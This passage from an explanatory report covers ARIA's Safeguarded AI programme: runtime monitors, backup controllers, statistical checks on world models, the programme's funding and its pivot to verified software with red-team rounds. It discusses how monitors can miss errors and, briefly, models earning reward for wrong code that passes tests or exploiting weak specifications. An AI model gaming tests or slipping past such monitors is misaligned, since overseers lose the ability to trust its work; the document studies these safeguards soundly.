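4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

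The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has a safe plan to follow. Both controllers can be wrong without endangering the system. For a self-driving car, each plan might end with the car parked at the side of the road.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that start around a circle and try to fly straight across it. The backup was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system that researchers have mostly analysed with two aircraft. With three aircraft and only the networks in control, two came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the decision module set to keep aircraft 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen.

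The module also kept aircraft nearer to their intended routes. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart by sending them on long detours. With the module, the closest approach was 1,600 feet.

Simulation speed could be a problem in practice. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, in the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate fifteen aircraft only about seven seconds ahead, but an aircraft takes nearly two minutes to cross the circle. A real system would probably need to split the work across many processors.

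The more basic limit is that the module's predictions rely on a model that Mehmood and colleagues assume is accurate. If the real aircraft turn more slowly than the simulated ones, the stored plan may also end in a collision. The model can include some uncertainty, but this covers only errors within the stated limits. In a second test, with seven robots, the module allowed for small random disturbances to every robot's position and speed, and checked a plan against all of them in about two milliseconds.

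A simplex system mainly protects against a bad controller, whereas ModelPlex also protects against a bad model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors check the controller's decisions, as simplex monitors do, but also check whether the physical system follows the model. A gatekeeper needs both kinds of protection. In ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann has kept the arrangement of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. The certificate also has to cover the handover between controllers, including the time it takes.

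### When the model gives only probabilities

A single reading can refute a model that sets firm limits. If the model limits the hospital's use to between 15 and 25 units of charge per hour, a battery that starts the hour with 80 units must end it with between 55 and 65, so a reading of 50 refutes the model. For supply line failures, the model gives only a probability, so one failure can't refute it. The monitor has to count failures and compare the total with the number that would be likely under the model.

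In 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the model predicts 0.1 failures on average. Suppose there are three. If the average is λ, the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2),

which is about 0.00015 for λ = 0.1. The engineers may have used a range of failure rates instead, from 0.0001 to 0.0004 per hour. Even at the top of that range, where λ is 0.4, the chance is only about 0.008. Either way, the hospital should withdraw the certificate. If the line really fails three times in 1,000 hours, the plan with five low-battery hours has a daily blackout risk of about 0.015, which is fifteen times the limit. Even the cautious two-hour plan has a risk of 0.006.

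This calculation is valid only if the engineers chose the 1,000 hours in advance. If they look every hour and pick out the worst six weeks, they will find unlikely-looking runs even if the model is correct. One remedy is to keep a score that starts at 1 and compares the top of the range, 0.0004, with a higher failure rate, say 0.003. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.003/0.0004 = 7.5, and each hour without a failure multiplies it by 0.997/0.9996, or about 0.9974.

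If the true rate is anywhere in the range, the score never rises on average. The gambler's argument behind the battery certificate then shows that the chance of the score ever reaching some number *k* is at most 1/*k*, however often anyone checks it. After three failures in 1,000 hours the score is about 31, and if the true rate is in the range, the chance of ever reaching a score that high is at most about 3 per cent. This is weaker evidence than 0.008 suggests, but still enough to act on.

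How much evidence to require before withdrawing the certificate depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose the hospital withdraws it whenever a block of 1,000 hours contains three failures. If the true failure rate is at the top of the range, this causes a false alarm about once in 14 years. If the true rate is 0.001, two and a half times the top of the range, the alarm takes 17 months on average. With a threshold of two failures, the alarm takes about five months, but there is a false alarm about every two years. If the hospital responds by keeping the battery full for two weeks while engineers inspect the line, a false alarm costs £560 in lost savings under the two-hour plan. The lower threshold is clearly better here. The choice would be harder for a factory that has to stop production.

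An alarm shows that the model is wrong, but not which model is right. Engineers can prepare by writing several models, dropping those that the observations contradict, and allowing only plans that are safe under all the rest. Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies this idea to AI that learns by trial and error, and assumes that one of the models is accurate. That assumption may not hold for the hospital. Even with a cracked transformer, the chance of three failures in 1,000 hours is only about 1.4 per cent, so perhaps neither the "sound" nor the "cracked" model is right. The hospital can then keep the battery full until someone understands the line, but many other systems have no option that is safe under so few assumptions.

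### Approving a plan for a limited time

Monitoring works best when nobody has to trust the same certificate for long. This is one reason to approve a policy for only a limited period and then verify it again.

A short period makes the proof easier because fewer things can happen. A schedule for one day in January does not have to be safe in a heatwave, and its proof can start from the battery's measured charge instead of covering every possible charge. The model's errors also have less time to add up. An hourly error of 0.0001 in the model's probabilities can add up to 0.0024 to the risk over a day and up to 0.58 over a year.

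Monitoring also becomes easier, because the model has to stay accurate only until the next approval, when engineers can update it with everything they have observed since the last one. After the three line failures, they could raise the failure rate in the model before anyone approves the next day's schedule. With a yearly certificate, they would have to rely on the alarm to interrupt a plan already under way.

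However, a plan can look safe because its harm falls after the period ends. The cheapest schedule for today may leave the battery empty at midnight, exposing tomorrow's schedule to a risk it cannot avoid. The specification must therefore define how each period ends, such as with a full battery. Mehmood and colleagues, for example, accept a plan only if it ends with all the aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart for several seconds.

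Slow damage is harder to deal with. A schedule that wears the battery out in two years does almost nothing to it in one day, so it could pass 700 daily checks in a row. The hospital would need a separate limit on wear, with its own model of how batteries age.

### What monitoring cannot catch

A monitor can compare the model only with what the sensors measure. Suppose heat can shut down the hospital's battery, but neither the model nor the sensors cover heat. On a hot day, the sensors show a full battery, a working line and power in the wards, and these readings agree with the model until the blackout. This does not contradict the ModelPlex theorem, which covers the system only up to the latest reading.

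Mitsch and Platzer prove that their monitors stay correct when quantities outside the model change, such as the water's temperature. That is reasonable for the tank, because if warm water did affect the level, the level readings would show it. But no reading shows the battery's shutdown until the hospital needs the battery. A thermometer would help, but someone would have to suspect heat before adding one. Such gaps can matter more if developers retrain the AI after every alarm, because its remaining errors may be the ones that leave the readings normal.

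Rare harms are also difficult because monitoring helps only if there are near misses to count. Engineers at the hospital get early warnings by counting line failures, most of which do no damage while the battery is full. Suppose that, according to the model for a machine that makes synthetic DNA, one order in a million is dangerous, but the true figure is one in 10,000. The machine would have a 61 per cent chance of filling 5,000 orders without an incident, compared with 99.5 per cent if the model were right. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence for the model, and the first clear evidence against it could be an outbreak.

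Even a prompt alarm can only stop the next action. If a geoengineering measure dries out a region, the harvest may have failed before rainfall records differ from the model's predictions. The black-box simplex method would refuse any action that leaves no safe plan, but it uses the model to identify those actions. If the model wrongly treats an action as reversible, the action passes the check beforehand, and the alarm comes too late to reverse it.

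The backup controller also needs a model. A backup that recharges the battery and keeps it full fails along with the main schedule if the battery shuts down in the heat. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup that has to satisfy only a smaller core of the safety rules and uses a world model with weaker assumptions. They suggest there could be several levels of backup, and they want the monitors to act before the assumptions fail. A car that only has to pull over needs a model of its brakes and the nearby road, but it can do without most predictions about where other drivers want to go. It still needs a safe place to stop, and the side of a motorway may not be safe in thick fog.

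## What the Safeguarded AI programme funded and why it changed course

ARIA gave the Safeguarded AI programme £59 million to find out whether gatekeepers, monitors and backup controllers could work in practice. The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. By December 2026, ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three original strands, cut another short, and moved the demonstrations from physical systems to software.

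### Three claims to refute

In the original thesis, Dalrymple gave each strand a sceptical claim to refute.

| Strand | Claim to refute | Evidence ARIA wanted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Software that lets experts without mathematical training build models and specifications, and a checker for AI-written proofs | ARIA has enlarged this strand and is still building the software |
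| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete economically | A trained controller that, in simulation, performs better than uncertified ones and copes better with adverse events | ARIA cancelled the strand in November 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI, because businesses would adopt ordinary AI instead | An organisation that runs one in production | ARIA funded a first phase, then turned the strand over to cybersecurity |

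The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. AI would have to improve on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations. The candidates were electricity grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and the allocation of mobile-phone signals.

Dalrymple set seven criteria for choosing a field. One was that its dynamics should be "known in principle". The difficulty should come from the number of parts in the system, or less ideally from slow computation, not from gaps in the science or things nobody can measure. Small errors in the starting conditions should not cause large errors in the predictions. The field also needed an existing controller for comparison and problems of many sizes, from trivial ones to one whose solution would transform the field. The other criteria were a strong need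 for reliability, a way to avoid biased data, and potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

These are sensible criteria for a first demonstration, but they favour fields where a world model is least likely to leave something out. Success on the grid would have been weak evidence that the approach would work for ecosystems or economies. Dalrymple's list of candidates was looser than his criteria, since it included weather prediction, a standard example of sensitivity to starting conditions.

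### Making an international agreement rational

Dalrymple also had the political aim of making it rational for the main players in AI, such as states, to agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In his simplified model, their choice depends mainly on how many years the restriction would have to last before it was safe to lift, and how much of unrestricted AI's economic value they could collect in the meantime.

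Some made-up payoffs for two states show how this works. Suppose each state values racing ahead alone at 60, a race between both at 40, and holding back alone at 10. The result then depends on how much each values an agreement that both keep:

- At 30, both states prefer the race, and there is nothing to negotiate. Game theorists call this a deadlock.
- At 50, both would prefer the agreement, but each would gain by breaking it, because 60 is more than 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
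- At 70, neither gains by breaking the agreement as long as the other keeps it. This is a stag hunt.

A shorter wait and a larger income during it both make the agreement more valuable. Dalrymple thought that people in 2024 expected a wait of 30 years and an income of 3 per cent of what unrestricted AI would earn, which puts the players in a deadlock. He hoped that a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, which would be enough for a stag hunt. He estimated that the actual figures after such a programme would be 10 years and 20 per cent.

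But a stag hunt has two stable outcomes. If each state expects the other to race, racing is still the better choice, because it yields 40 rather than 10. A successful demonstration would therefore have made an agreement possible but not ensured it. States would also need to know that their rivals were complying. A certificate shows only that one plan passed a check, so a rival could still be running another AI elsewhere without any checks.

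### What the money paid for

ARIA first funded mathematical theory. It lists 22 theory projects, of which 15 are active and seven have closed. Together, the teams were to write a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. ARIA expected teams to switch problems as often as every month, so a closed project has not necessarily failed.

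Several of the projects address difficulties in the hospital battery example. Mirco Giacobbe's team at Birmingham is extending supermartingale certificates, the kind that bounded the risk of a blackout, to specifications in temporal logic. Fernando Rosas's team at Sussex is studying how to build world models from abstractions at several scales. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford is working on how to formally certify AI agents.

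Two other project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions through "assume-guarantee" reasoning. Engineers using this method prove that each part of a system behaves well as long as its neighbours stay within stated limits, then combine the proofs. Large physical systems such as power grids need something like this because their parts affect one another, so a certificate can't treat them as separate.

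ARIA then offered software developers £14.2 million to build the toolkit, enough for three to six teams, according to *ARIA*, an early 2025 funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. In the revised thesis, Ammann describes a database designed for many AI agents working at once. Each agent works on its own copy of the models and proofs, and the copies merge later. An agent can add a theorem only with a proof that passes the checker, and adding new facts does not require rechecking old ones.

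That last feature matters for proofs that run to millions of lines. By default, everything in this strand is to be licensed as open source or on similarly permissive terms.

Nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, began work on the applications strand in 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). In the deliberately modest first phase, the teams worked part-time, finding out what potential users needed and drafting models and specifications by hand while others built the tools.

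ARIA's overview of the programme features one of these teams, which studies the supply of medicines. Its leaders, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, run a start-up called HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described, and picked out the most promising uses for AI. It is now working with industrial partners.

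This is useful preparation, and the interviews give some evidence about whether anyone would use a safeguarded AI, although people often like the idea of a product but never buy it. The work is still far from the promised demonstration. ARIA's account of the team includes no measured saving and no comparison between a certified controller and the planning methods companies already use.

### The cancelled strand

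The machine-learning strand was the most sensitive part of the original plan. Dalrymple saw a substantial risk in a method for making AI reliably meet *any* specification, because the specification might ignore some of the people it affects. He therefore wanted a single UK organisation with strong security to do all of this strand's work and keep much of it private. A board with a public-interest mission would decide what to release.

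In its call for proposals, ARIA (2025) said the host would also have to set new standards for governance and security. Up to five teams of one or two people received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. The winner, a non-profit, was to receive £18 million and work from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

ARIA stopped the selection shortly before the deadline for applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He now expected leading AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping, which had not occurred to Dalrymple, and the chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards.

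As evidence, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, had found the same for the last four or five models.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple wanted the toolkit to cover software, hardware and teams of AI agents as well as controllers for physical systems. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on it. A model can sometimes earn a reward for wrong code that passes the tests. Requiring a proof prevents this because a proof has to cover every case, but a model could still exploit a weak specification.

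The programme originally planned to keep much of the machine-learning research inside one secure organisation. It now invites all AI companies to use the tools to make their own models better at formal reasoning.

### From the power grid to cybersecurity

Early in 2026, ARIA dropped the second phase of the applications strand, in which two to four full teams would have built safeguarded AI for physical systems such as grids and supply chains. ARIA allowed the nine existing projects to run to their planned end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

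ARIA said the demonstration had lost much of its purpose. It was meant to show that people could get value from powerful AI through a gatekeeper, with far less risk than through a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, and ARIA now considered that assumption false. The reasoning is sound for misuse. If anyone can use a dangerous model directly, a gatekeeper at a grid operator does not stop an attacker from using the same model without one. But the operator still has another reason to use a gatekeeper, which is to keep its own AI from causing a power cut.

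The programme's leadership changed around the same time. Dalrymple became its technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director. ARIA's overview page still listed her as director in October 2026. By December she was no longer on the page's team list and no successor was listed, although the page still included the announcement of her appointment. It is therefore unclear who directs the programme now.

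In the revised thesis of May 2026, the programme gave up the original form of its political aim. Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a large retreat from the first thesis, which proposed a way for states to avoid racing. The programme now mostly accepts that powerful AI will spread and tries to limit the damage. Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what governments and engineers believe is achievable, which could revive the idea of an agreement later.

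ARIA opened its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026, arguing that attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software today. The call defines "pure cyber" as attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. Such an attack works by finding an input that makes the code do something its designers did not intend. No such input exists if engineers have specified everything the code may do and proved that it does nothing else.

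The definition excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers, and physical side channels such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Perfect proofs would therefore not prevent most of the damage, though defenders could then concentrate on the remaining kinds of attack.

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labour it required. The seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years to verify, and the CompCert compiler took six. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* cites a project by the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the Lean language. The project used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

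The example also shows how much depends on the specification, since a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

### The eight projects and their attackers

By October 2026, ARIA had chosen eight projects and committed £22 million to them, more than a third of the programme's budget. ARIA says their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA kept the call open for a second round, which closed on 31 October, and applicants were to hear by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

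One example in the call of what ARIA was looking for is the control software for a private network built on WireGuard, a widely used protocol for encrypted connections. The software decides which devices may see and reach which others. A proof would have to show that only authorised devices can see and reach others, even when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. The imagined attacker can tamper with the control messages, try to enrol a device of their own, or take over one legitimate device and use its old settings to reach others.

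The encrypted tunnel itself and the system that issues identities are outside the proof. The engineers assume that both work.

Another example is the part of an SSH server that faces the network. Administrators use SSH to control computers remotely, so one bug can expose millions of machines. The world model is simple, because a remote attacker can send any sequence of bytes and the proof has to cover them all. Other suggested targets were proof checkers and the systems that run AI models, where an attacker might steal a model or read users' prompts. ARIA expects AI provers to find any flaw that lets a proof checker accept a false statement.

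Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then a separate "red team", which can watch the work throughout, spends a week trying to break it. No organisation can be both a builder and the attacker. In the eighth week, the builders study the red team's report and choose their next target, which should become more ambitious as AI improves. A project that runs from September 2026 to November 2027 would face about seven rounds of attack.

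The attacks are meant to find flaws that the proofs miss. ARIA acknowledges that these could include gaps in the specification, attack routes that the description of the attacker omits, and false assumptions about the rest of the computer.

But one week is short compared with the six weeks that attackers had in DARPA's HACMS programme. Finding nothing in a week is weak evidence that the specification is complete, especially against attackers who can keep looking for years. ARIA requires every team to publish its specifications and proofs, which should help because anyone can look for what they leave out.

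### Did faster AI cause the change?

ARIA says the programme changed course because AI advanced faster than expected. Another reading is that the programme retreated to software because a world model is easiest to write there. ARIA has not given this reason, but some of its own documents support it.

Faster AI progress explains the end of the machine-learning strand well, at least for proof search. Dalrymple predicted in November 2025 that leading models would soon acquire the necessary skills by default, and within a year they had. Tom Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that formal verification had long been too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's proofs about 123 software libraries changed that without ARIA's help.

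The strand was also meant to train AI to write world models, but the prediction has been less accurate for that task because omissions remain a problem.

Faster AI also explains why defending software is urgent. When ARIA opened its call, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and a later Claude model had found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The threat has grown since then. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills.

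But faster AI alone does not explain why ARIA left the grid, because better models should also have made a safeguarded grid controller easier to build. The case for software also depends on how well people can describe it. ARIA makes this argument explicitly in the cybersecurity call, which describes the attack surface as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable", a description that would not fit a supply chain. The revised thesis likewise lists physical dynamics, random environments and trained components among the things that formal methods cannot yet handle.

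Dalrymple gave a reason that fits both readings. He expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme had to have an effect sooner. He also said that feedback is much faster in information technology. A team can attack a verified program the week after finishing it, while a grid operator might need years to find out whether a model of the grid omits a rare kind of failure.

The agency's leadership may have mattered too. In November 2025, ARIA named Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, as its next chief executive, to start in February 2026 (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*). She can't have been the only cause, because her predecessor approved the end of the machine-learning strand and Dalrymple was considering a verified firewall before she started.

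The programme probably changed when it did because AI was advancing faster, but the ease of describing software seems to better explain its new direction. There is little sign that the physical projects failed. ARIA thought some of the nine teams deserved extensions, still funds mathematics that covers continuous and random systems, and still names grid balancing as a possible demonstration.

They did not succeed in the way Dalrymple had planned either, because ARIA ended the strand before any team could put a certified controller into production. The programme has not tested his claims that such a controller could compete with ordinary AI and that organisations would adopt it. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027. If it does, a new team would have less than a year to test those claims.
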